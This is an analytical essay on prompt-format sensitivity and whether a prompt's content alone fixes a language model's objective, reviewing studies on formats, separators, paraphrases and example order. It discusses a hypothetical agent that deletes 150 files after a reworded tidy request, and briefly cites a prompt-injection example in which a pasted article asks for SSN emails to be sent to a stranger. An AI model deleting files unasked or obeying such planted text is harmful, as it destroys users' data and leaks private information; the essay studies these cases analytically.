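# What prompt-format sensitivity shows about whether a prompt fixes a language model's goal

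## What does it mean to say that a prompt fixes a model's goal?

Prompt-format sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to respond differently when someone changes the layout, wording or order of a request without changing the task. Most researchers who measure it treat it as a practical nuisance, since it makes test scores hard to compare and products hard to rely on. People often say that you give a language model a goal by writing the goal down, but that description is at best incomplete if the layout of the prompt matters as well as its content.

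A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of Internet text, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Almost any task can be written as text, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Embers of Autoregression*, so one program can translate, do sums and write code. Most models in public use have also gone through instruction tuning, a second, much shorter phase in which developers train the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can give different outputs.

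A prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers. The term was once used more narrowly: *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that the 2020 GPT-3 paper counted only "llama" as the prompt in "Translate English to French: llama". A prompt need not state its task. If one line pairs "Night" with "Noche" and the next has "Morning" and a blank, a model will normally fill in the Spanish word. A prompt that includes worked examples like this is called a few-shot prompt. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text.

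An agent is a language model that acts over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models using tools in a loop on their own. The programmer Simon Willison prefers a version that ends "to achieve a goal". His definition presupposes a goal but doesn't specify where it comes from.

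### One planner, many goals

A language model's goal is usually said to come from its prompt. On this view, training produces a general-purpose planner, which can do many things but has little agenda of its own, and the prompt supplies the aim. If the prompt changes from "book me a flight" to "find the bug in this program", the same model pursues a different goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) puts part of this view into notation. It describes behaviour by a policy π(a | x), the probability of taking action a given input x, and defines a "goal-conditional agent" as one whose input x includes the task.

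OpenAI prescribes something close to this picture. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows a model to pursue only those goals that the applicable instructions entail. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 version of the spec that models in production do not fully match it. The company revised the spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Some arguments for the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, also rely on this picture.

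The picture contains two claims. One is that changing what a prompt asks for changes what the model goes after, and hardly anyone disputes this. The other is that the content of the prompt is enough: once the content is in place, it does not matter how the writer put it. This is the content claim, and it works as an invariance condition. Write O(p) for the objective that a given model pursues under prompt p, with the same tools and surroundings throughout. Then:

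if content(p) = content(p′), then O(p) = O(p′).

The condition is much stronger than saying that "the prompt" determines the goal. A model given exactly the same characters twice computes the same probabilities both times, apart from hardware quirks, so the prompt would determine the goal even in a model whose goal changed whenever a comma was added or removed.

De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, give a similar-looking condition for reasoning problems, M(p) ≡ M(τ(p)). Here M(p) is the agent's solution to problem p, τ rewrites the problem so that every correct solution stays correct, and ≡ means that the two solutions are equivalent. Their condition compares solutions, whereas the content claim compares objectives, and neither implies the other. A student who gets a sum right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday presumably wanted the right answer on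 both days. Conversely, two prompts that give a model different aims might lead to identical actions in one test and to different actions only when the circumstances change. Experiments that compare outputs therefore provide only indirect evidence about the content claim.

Taken literally, the condition covers every pair of prompts, so a single counterexample would refute it, but that refutation is too easy to be interesting. The important questions are how often the condition fails, for which models, and whether it fails when the text makes the stakes of the task clear.

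### How to tell what a system is after

An objective here is the outcome that best explains and predicts what a system does across situations. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it. A stronger version is interpretationism, which holds that to have beliefs and desires is roughly to behave in a way that they would explain well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses interpretationism to argue that language models do have such states. The definition of an objective used here needs only the claim about prediction.

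*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or the right end. The score measures how much better an observer can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it is after the cheese than by flipping a coin. Because the mouse may make mistakes, the observer considers models of a cheese-seeking mouse, from random to flawless, and uses the one that predicts best. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model, minus the average under a coin flip. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

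Researchers have to infer objectives in this way because no other method is enough. The instruction in the prompt shows what its writer wanted, but inferring the model's objective from the instruction would make the content claim true by definition. A model's own statement of its goal is another output, and may also vary with the form of the question. Researchers can also learn something by looking inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a rough map of the grid an agent was navigating, and some of its planned moves, from the agent's internal activity. They argue that behavioural tests need this kind of supplement, but also state that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

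Behaviour alone does not determine a goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 on the measure above, since its moves can be predicted perfectly from the cheese's position. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split behaviour into a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Preferring simple explanations does not help, they argue, because pursuing a reward competently is about as simple to describe as pursuing its opposite so badly that the behaviour is the same. An observer therefore needs assumptions about the planner that do not come from the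 behaviour itself.

If a model behaves differently under two prompts, we can attribute the change to its objective only by assuming that it plans the same way under both. Prompt sensitivity puts this assumption in doubt, since a badly laid out prompt might leave the objective alone and make the planning worse. Arghal and colleagues list favourable conditions under which experiments can identify a goal: the observer sees everything, the agent optimises perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can redesign those environments at will. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

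Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical still. Goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it within a certain margin, and a mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that the measurement cannot be considered objective. Even if most of this is right, a tester can still make comparisons by fixing a list of candidate objectives beforehand and checking which one best predicts the model's behaviour under each wording. The result then depends on the list, so the tester should publish the two together.

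### Which changes leave the content alone

A change to a prompt is meaning-preserving if a competent reader would think it left the content the same. Researchers have applied the label to several kinds of change, and it fits some much better than others.

Punctuation and layout are the safest features of a prompt to call irrelevant, since it is hard to see how replacing a colon with a dash could give a model any information about its task. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar of prompt formats in which a field consists of a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. Two formats are equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same labels. They may differ in separators, spacing, capitalisation of labels and style of numbering. The paper deliberately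 rules out synonyms and fixes the choice and order of the worked examples.

Some formatting changes also change what a prompt means. Capital letters in the middle of an instruction convey emphasis. Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, text inside quotation marks carries no authority by default, whereas the same words in plain text count as an instruction.

Paraphrases are less certain than layout changes to preserve a prompt's meaning. In *AgentDiff*, a study of reworded questions put to agents, Zhang and Guo (2026) separate paraphrases and synonym swaps from changes of layout and order. They call the first group "meaning-bearing" because these changes alter the words that carry the sense, though they accept that all the changes formally preserve meaning. To check that a rewording preserved meaning, they had a second model accept it only if correct solutions to both versions would give the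 same answer. That is a good test for an arithmetic problem, but it would be a weak one for an instruction to an agent, because there is often no single correct answer and the tone may legitimately affect what the agent does.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how consistently models grade text when their prompts are paraphrased. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between gradings was 0.89 with a fixed prompt and 0.24 across paraphrases, although an automatic measure rated the paraphrases more than 0.93 similar in meaning. The proposed explanation is that models respond to pragmatic cues, such as which point a sentence puts first, how formal it is, and what it hints at. A human grader would pick up some of these cues too, and to that extent the model is responding to information, but it seems doubtful that they alone would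 lower a careful human's agreement to 0.24.

Whether reordering a prompt changes what it asks for depends on what is reordered. Independent facts in a word problem can go in any sequence, and so, in principle, can worked examples and answer options, since a list has to have some order. But the order of instructions can matter, because "Back up the files and update the system" implies that the backup comes first, and under the *Model Spec*, a later message supersedes an earlier one of equal rank where the two conflict.

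Placement, meaning which part of the prompt a text sits in, can carry the most information of all. In OpenAI's scheme, a developer's message outranks a user's, and text from a web page or another tool has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. In one of the document's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a line asking for emails containing "SSN" to be sent to a stranger's address. A model that treated this line like the rest of the user's request would be dangerous. For any model that has learned such a ranking, moving a sentence from one role to another therefore changes the prompt's content, while moving it from the top to the bottom of a single message is closer to a change of layout.

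Some studies also add text. De Zarzà and colleagues pad problems with elaboration, set them in a business or academic context, or append contrasts with other scenarios, and Zhang and Guo insert an irrelevant sentence. These additions do not fit the definition well. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that their contrasts do not strictly preserve meaning and serve as a control, yet they count them among eight "semantic-preserving" transformations in their abstract. One of their main findings is that the contrasts destabilised every family of models, but this is not a failure of invariance, because the contrasts may have changed the meaning of the problems.

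### The deleted files

Suppose a user gives an agent access to a folder of four hundred invoices, drafts and old installers, with the prompt "Please tidy this folder." The agent sorts everything into subfolders. The user restores the folder and tries again with "This folder needs a tidy, please", and this time a hundred and fifty files disappear. No competent reader would see a difference in content between the two requests, but the result is not yet a counterexample to the content claim, because at least four things could have produced it.

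Rewording the prompt may have changed the agent's objective from a folder in which things are easy to find to a folder with few files. If so, the agent should also behave differently in other situations. Given the reworded prompt, it should remove files from other folders too, and when the system refuses a deletion, it should look for another way to get rid of the file.

Alternatively, the agent may have been trying both times to do what the user wanted, and the rewording made it more likely to interpret "tidy" as including throwing things out. In that case, adding "keep every file" should remove the difference at once. OpenAI's document gives a similar example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It classes this under misaligned goals, which include misunderstandings of the task, and treats execution errors separately. That grouping makes sense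 for a company concerned with preventing harm, but it combines having a different goal with misunderstanding the instruction, the two explanations that a test of the content claim most needs to distinguish.

Lack of ability is another possible explanation. The agent may have meant to move old files into a subfolder called "archive" and forgotten to create it. On many systems, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file, so each new file overwrites the last. The log would list just over 150 moves and no deletions. Everitt and colleagues designed their measure to address this problem. They test a model on the parts of a task separately, estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that estimate with its actual performance. Low performance is then evidence against the model pursuing the goal only if the model was able to do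 better.

Finally, chance can make two wordings appear to differ. If the agent deletes files in one run out of twenty with either wording, a tester who tries each wording once will see a difference in almost one comparison out of ten. Running the identical prompt many times shows how much the results vary by chance, which gives a noise floor. De Zarzà and colleagues include an "identity" transformation, which returns the problem unchanged, for this reason.

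These explanations can combine, and there is no sharp border between having a different objective and reading the prompt differently. If the agent takes "tidy" to mean "discard" whenever it gets the reworded prompt, then "fewer files" predicts its behaviour very well, and by the definition above it has a different objective. Described more coarsely, its objective is still the same, to carry out the request. This is a practical example of Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of grain. The most workable test is probably to tell the agent plainly what the user wants. If that corrects its behaviour, it had misread the prompt, but if it carries on regardless, it is more natural to say that it has a different goal.

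The folder prompt is also underspecified. "Tidy" does not settle whether files may be deleted, so the agent has to decide. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested sixty plausible requirements across three tasks, leaving some of them out of the prompt. Models often guessed the missing requirements correctly, but they did so inconsistently, and the guesses were more likely to degrade when developers updated the model. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) examines how much measured sensitivity comes from prompts that contain no instruction at all. When a prompt omits a requirement, its wording may only affect which of the permitted readings the model adopts. Strictly speaking, the invariance condition still fails, because two prompts with the same content led to different aims, but someone who believes prompts can fix goals can reply that the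 user never fully specified one. A fairer test would use prompts that say whether the agent may delete anything.

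## How much do formatting and wording change what models do?

Most measurements of prompt sensitivity use questions with one right answer, such as sums or multiple-choice quizzes, which leave the model little to decide. Researchers ask a model the same questions in several forms and compare the scores. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the form has affected the output. It is much harder to tell from scores whether the form has affected anything deeper than the output, and a total score is a poor guide even to how much of the output has changed.

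### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that estimates how much a model's score varies across equivalent formats. It generates these formats from a grammar of labels, separators and text. A full format joins several fields with another string, such as a line break or "||". In a list, the label also includes an item number, which has a style (1, A, a or Roman numerals) and a wrapper such as round or square brackets.

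Under the paper's strict definition, "Passage: " is equivalent to "PASSAGE - " but not to "Text: ". Further restrictions keep the formats natural and coherent. If the original format uses the same separator in two places, both must change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, any instruction that mentions A and B must change to match.

The quantity of interest is the performance spread. Take a set of equivalent formats p₁, …, pₙ, a dataset D, and a metric m, which here is accuracy. Then:

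spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D).

Computing the spread directly for 320 formats and 1,000 questions would require 320,000 answers. FormatSpread instead uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing limited tests among options whose success rates are unknown. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over that format's true accuracy, initially centred on the accuracy of the original format. In each round it draws one value at random from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results, so promising formats get more tests. Half of the answers go to finding the best format this way, and the other half to finding the worst by picking the lowest draw instead. With 51,200 answers, the search came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the same number evenly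 among the formats came within four.

The main experiment covered 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 classification. For each task, Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats at random and included either one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every setting that used Meta's LLaMA-2 models. The largest spread, 76 points, came from LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters.

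These numbers depend on how many formats the researchers try, because testing more formats can widen the range but not narrow it. With 320 formats per task and one worked example, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All of these models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are not estimates for current ones.

Very small changes could produce large effects. One task asked whether a short passage involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. When the model's answer was taken to be the option it gave the highest probability, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would be expected to score 25%. In a separate comparison that scored the text the model wrote, accuracy was higher with the colons, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

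Format also affected which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-70B or LLaMA-2-13B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Good formats also didn't carry over well from one model to another. If one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

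Formats that help one model mostly do not help others, which suggests that the formats have the same content. If the better formats worked mainly by conveying something more, such as a clearer structure for the question, the same formats should help most models. It seems more likely that each model has its own quirks.

### A single character

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples often included in test prompts. They tried thirty separators, including the line break, comma, hash sign and question mark. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and on two other question sets.

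On MMLU the spread was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B, all openly available instruction-tuned models. Su and colleagues could put any of the three in first place by choosing the separator. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was only slightly less sensitive on MMLU, with a spread of 16 points, and on a commonsense test it was more sensitive than the 8B version, with a spread of 40 points against 29.

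The largest spread was 46 points, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 78.6% when an "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when a question mark did. Its average over the thirty characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The separator comes straight after the previous example's answer, so a question mark there could make that answer look doubtful. Sclar and colleagues' grammar would not have allowed this character as a separator. The result still shows that one odd choice can ruin a score, but GPT-4o was much steadier across the other 29 characters than the 46-point spread suggests.

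Su and colleagues also partly fixed the problem by adding a line at the top of the prompt that told the model which character separated the examples. Averaged over all the characters, this raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU by 14.2 points. A competent reader would not need the line, because the pattern is obvious after an example or two. The gain suggests that at least some of the errors came from misreading where one example ended and the next began. Such errors give no reason to think the model had a different goal.

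### Rewording the question

Two 2024 papers shaped later work on paraphrased prompts. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues paraphrased the instructions in test prompts and found that wording changed both scores and rankings, so they argued that benchmarks should use several prompts for each task. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues paraphrased individual user requests and reported the best, worst and average result for each. They argued that the worst result is more informative than the average, because users can't know in advance which wording will fail.

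*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) applied the same idea to medicine. The study altered 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, in two ways. Lexical changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", while syntactic changes altered sentence structure or substituted related phrases. Five older models answered the questions, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised medical models. The share of valid replies was 98–99% with the original questions, about 96% after lexical changes and 93–95% after syntactic ones. The share of valid replies that also followed the instructions, for example on output format, fell from 97–99% to 90–95% after syntactic changes.

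Alkaeed concludes that minor changes of phrasing can produce harmful outputs, and gives an example in which a restructured prompt led a model to diagnose fluid in the lungs instead of the correct chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The overall figures support a weaker claim. The paper measures only the proportion of replies that were valid, but its conclusion treats this as accuracy. On 100 questions, a fall of five points is about five replies. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. One of Alkaeed's examples of a synonym replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). The study is reasonable evidence that rewording has a small effect on whether these models give a usable reply, but it provides little evidence on how often rewording changes the medical advice.

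### What a total leaves out

All of the spreads above compare totals, and a total can stay nearly still while many of the answers beneath it change. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two formats and gets 620 right under format A and 700 right under format B. The spread is 8 points. The number of answers that went from right to wrong or back could be anywhere from 80 to 680:

| Questions | Fewest changes | Most changes |
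|---|---|---|
| Right under both formats | 620 | 320 |
| Right under A, wrong under B | 0 | 300 |
| Wrong under A, right under B | 80 | 380 |
| Wrong under both formats | 300 | 0 |
| **Total that changed** | **80** | **680** |

The same two totals could result from very different changes. At one extreme, format B corrects 80 mistakes and changes no other results. At the other, the model misses 300 questions it got right under format A and gets 380 right that it had missed, so its results differ on two thirds of the test. If success under A had no connection with success under B, about 450 answers would change from right to wrong or wrong to right.

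*SecJev* (2026), a study of small models that make security decisions, paraphrased 100 questions in each of 14 tasks. On one task, a 9-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to both wordings only 77% of the time, although its accuracy changed by just one point. On two other tasks, its accuracy fell from 95% to 89% and rose from 88% to 95%, respectively. Across all 1,400 questions, it got one fewer right after paraphrasing. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave at least two different answers to paraphrases of the same question in 15% to 30% of cases.

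*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of how rewording a question changes individual answers. It tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. A language model generated the rewordings and other models checked that each one kept the meaning. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. The median model answered 37% of MMLU questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. The figure was 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 20% to 24% on two sets of maths problems and a test of tool use. On about 11% of MMLU questions, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result to most of the rewordings.

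Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed when Faghih and colleagues used average accuracy over all the wordings instead of ordinary accuracy. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.90 to 0.99, on a scale where 1 means identical. Someone who looked only at the ranking could easily conclude that wording no longer matters.

Some of this variation is chance, so Faghih and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered several hundred questions in seven wordings each, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within one wording. Rewording therefore has a real effect in that case, but more than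 a third of the disagreement would have appeared without any rewording.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *The Wording Effect*. They tested eight open models on maths and general knowledge, with about twenty rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

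The last figure is a worst case over twenty attempts, which is a severe test. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of causing a mistake, a model would get only about 36% of problems right on all twenty. So a model that is right 95% of the time on any given wording could produce roughly this result. Thakur and colleagues also find that rewording costs strong models more correct answers than it gains them, but much of that is because these models have few wrong answers to correct. Phi-4 started with 93.4% of its answers correct, so only 6.6% could improve.

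Some of the rewordings probably also changed the content. They include role-play framings, splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions, and changes that Thakur and colleagues label "content removal" and "added ambiguity". A language model checked that each new version still led to the same answer, but Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human did. Splitting a problem into smaller questions did the most damage, making 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, and extra white space did the least, at 11.7%. The eight models largely agreed on which changes did the most harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Models in the FormatSpread experiments showed no such agreement about formats. One plausible reason for the difference is that some of Thakur and colleagues' changes made the problems harder or less clear for any reader.

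Total accuracy is often good enough for choosing between products, but individual answers matter more for a question about goals, because an objective is a pattern in what a system does from case to case. A model might recommend the cautious treatment under one wording and the aggressive treatment under another, with each policy right 70% of the time. Its accuracy would be identical under both wordings, although its recommendations had changed systematically. An 8-point gap, on the other hand, might come entirely from right answers in a form that the marking software could not read, which would be no evidence about what the model was pursuing. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the answers question by question and checking whether the changes lean in a consistent direction. Changes that scatter at random are more likely to be lapses or noise.

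Marking each answer right or wrong still loses information, since it puts all wrong answers together. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, make this objection to accuracy spread. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is quite stable, and a model that gives a new wrong answer each time is not, but both score zero throughout. Their alternative ignores correctness. Take two wordings of a request, x₁ and x₂, and let y₂ be the model's reply to x₂. The index compares the probability of that same reply under each wording:

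(1/L) · |log( P(y₂ | x₁) / P(y₂ | x₂) )|

where L is the length of the reply in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The index averages this quantity over all pairs of wordings. If rewording makes no difference it is zero, and if it makes a ten-token reply a hundred times less likely, it is about 0.46. Because the method needs no right answer, it also works on open-ended requests, which are closer to the instructions that people give to agents. On models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Chatterjee and colleagues found that changes to the prompt template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrases had the largest effect on open-ended ones. The index needs the model's probabilities, however, and companies often do not disclose these in full.

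### Newer and stronger models

Results from 2026 suggest that the best models are less sensitive than those of 2023, though certainly not immune. The broadest comparison is Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, which altered the questions in popular benchmarks in four ways. They introduced typos and spacing errors, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrased the question. They judged that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the crucial information. The figures below show the largest loss of accuracy from each type of change, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

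| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model by a similar amount. Padding, the change closest to pure layout, lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points and the small open model's by more than twenty. Romanou and colleagues rightly emphasise that the commercial models remain sensitive, but the difference between models on padding seems at least as important. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and think it would probably do better with more. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss from typos and similar errors only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

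The study also reports that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two close neighbours is enough to count. Romanou and colleagues estimate that wording and format account for about half of the variation in results for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include random variation and are upper limits.

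Frontier models that reason at length before answering can look almost completely stable. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under three prompts: a plain question, an expert persona with a method to follow, and a demand for a single-letter answer. These prompts differ in content as well as form, yet each model's score moved by less than one point. Claude Opus 4 got about 22 questions wrong under each prompt, so no more than about 45 answers, or 4%, can have switched between right and wrong from one prompt to another. However, the test was very easy for these models, and a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary.

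Other checks on recent models are narrower. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models had to find the step at which a recorded task went wrong. Paraphrasing one step of the record moved Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy by less than half a point and GPT-4.1's by less than two, but the test did not reword the instructions. *PersistBench* (2026) measured how often models misuse what they remember about a user, which is closer to conduct than to accuracy. Paraphrasing 50 test cases changed the rate of one type of failure from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. The larger change is a net difference of only four cases.

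Other results suggest that stability depends on more than how advanced a model is. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that changes such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect. But *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten small models on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and found spreads from 3 to 92 points, with no clear relation to model size. Reasoning doesn't reliably improve stability either. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), where models scored a robot's behaviour against reworded instructions, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

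None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, and none tests a frontier model on hundreds of equivalent layouts, as Sclar and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. Most of the frontier results are also totals from a single run of each prompt. Faghih and colleagues do count changes in individual answers for GPT-5.4 mini, a fairly recent commercial model, but it is small and they did not include it in their repeated runs.

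## How much does the order of examples and answer options matter?

Paraphrasing a prompt always leaves some doubt about whether its content has changed. Shuffling the worked examples in a few-shot prompt, or the options under a multiple-choice question, leaves much less doubt because every word stays and only the order changes. Order affects the meaning of only a few items, such as an option that reads "both A and B".

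### Why an ideal learner would ignore the order

For worked examples, there is also a mathematical argument that order should not matter. Suppose that each example e (a film review with its label, say) is an independent draw from some task θ, so that once we know the task, one example tells us nothing about the next. The probability of seeing all the examples is then a product:

P(e₁, …, eₙ | θ) = P(e₁ | θ) × P(e₂ | θ) × … × P(eₙ | θ)

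A product is the same whatever the order of its factors. A learner that uses Bayes' rule to work out which task the examples came from arrives at

P(θ | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(e₁ | θ) × … × P(eₙ | θ),

so neither its beliefs about the task nor its prediction for a new review depends on the order. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies to language models, gives the converse: an endless exchangeable sequence always behaves like independent draws from some unknown source.

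Language models do not meet this standard. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a condition that any exchangeable predictor must satisfy: its predictions should not drift, on average, when it adds its own guesses to the examples. Leading model families failed the test. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that the failure is a matter of degree. They measure it in log loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to what comes next. By that measure, the models' predictions were closer to those of an ideal Bayesian than to those of a learner that copies the frequencies it has seen.

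The argument also assumes that the examples are independent draws, but they may not be. A teacher who arranges exercises from easy to hard conveys information through the order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Learn Step by Step*, found that arranging examples from simple to complex helped open models, and they attribute the models' ability to benefit from this order to instruction tuning. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) sorts examples by how many reasoning steps they need. But *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a rival approach that prioritises the hardest examples, so it is not obvious what an order is meant to convey.

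Even when the examples are independent, a model can't determine that for certain, so some sensitivity to their order is reasonable. Suppose a prompt shows two positive reviews followed by two negative ones. Random labels produce that sequence one time in sixteen, while a list sorted with the positive reviews first might produce it one time in five. A learner that starts with a 10% probability that the list is sorted should raise it to about 26%. Since the next item in a sorted list would be negative, this learner should put about 63% on "negative" before reading the next review. That preference should change the predicted label only for borderline reviews, but the early experiments found a much stronger effect of order.

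### GPT-3 and the last label

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 four labelled film reviews in each of the 24 possible orders and asked it to label others as positive or negative. The 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled 54.3% correctly with one order, barely better than guessing, and 93.4% with another. With only two examples, it labelled 88.5% correctly when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

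Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, saw similar swings, from over 85% to about 50%, and found that adding more examples did not remove them. One order scored 88.7% on the largest version of GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next largest. When they ranked the 24 orders by how well each worked, the rankings for the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. The good orders probably suited quirks of a particular model, like the good formats in Sclar and colleagues' experiments.

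The largest GPT-3 was much steadier than the 2.7-billion-parameter version on some tasks. The standard deviation of its accuracy on film reviews was 0.6 points, against 10.7 for the smaller model. But it was still 7.3 points when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases in the models' answers. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most common answer among the examples. In a test of factual recall, GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although only 24.7% of the correct answers were repeats. Recency bias, the only one of the three affected by reordering the examples, is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. It can outweigh the majority: after three positive examples and then one negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Common-token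 bias is a preference for words that appear often in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into fourteen equally common categories, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

### Dividing out the bias

These biases often shift the model's probabilities in a simple way. In one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave a high probability of "positive" to almost every review, so it made many errors. Requiring a probability of 68% rather than 50% for a "positive" answer would have raised its accuracy to 94%. The model could therefore tell good reviews from bad ones, but the 50% cut-off was too low.

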